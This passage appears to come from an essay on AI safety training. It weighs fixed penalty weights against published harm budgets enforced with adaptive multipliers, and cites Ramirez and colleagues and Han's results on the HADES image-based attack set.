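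Supporters of harm budgets also argue that budgets make developers more accountable. If a developer promises that at most 1 percent of answers will be harmful, anyone with access to the model can check the promise, and raising the limit to 2 percent is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. A model that was supposed to produce no unsafe answers can end up producing a few in return for more helpfulness, without anyone stating that trade-off.

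This is their most persuasive argument, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the trade-off curve or the quality of the algorithm. But it supports publishing and checking a limit more than it supports any training method. A developer could publish the limit, train with fixed weights and release only a model that meets the limit. Patients can also challenge a published weight. If the hospital announces that it accepts one harmed patient for 3 units of benefit, they can object to that rate, whereas a budget of 10 doesn't include one.

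Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties when the quantity is a preference to weigh against others, or when it is only a proxy with no meaningful threshold. Much of what designers call harm fits this description. A phone has a fixed memory limit, but there is no similar threshold between the tenth harmed patient and the eleventh unless the hospital runs out of beds. A penalty weight avoids setting an arbitrary limit in such cases, but the designer then has to justify an exchange rate between harm and benefit.

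Penalties are also simpler, because they need no extra variables, fit ordinary training software, and often give an acceptable result with moderate tuning. Adaptive multipliers may need damping, which adds settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues accept all this but don't think convenience justifies softening a real requirement. They add that if a multiplier never stops growing, this is a useful warning that no policy can meet the constraint. Han's refusal multiplier shows that endless growth can also mean the scorer is wrong, so the developer has to check the measurements before loosening the budget.

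The last objection is that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it in use. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalty generalises no better, which is fair, since neither method sees the new data. But a budget still gives developers a limit to check the results against, which a fixed weight, such as 2, does not. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training, Han's corrected model gave harmful answers to 12.8 percent of the prompts, compared with 28.9 percent after ordinary training. That is a large improvement, but it exceeds the budget of 10 percent, so a developer who had promised 10 percent would know that the model had failed.
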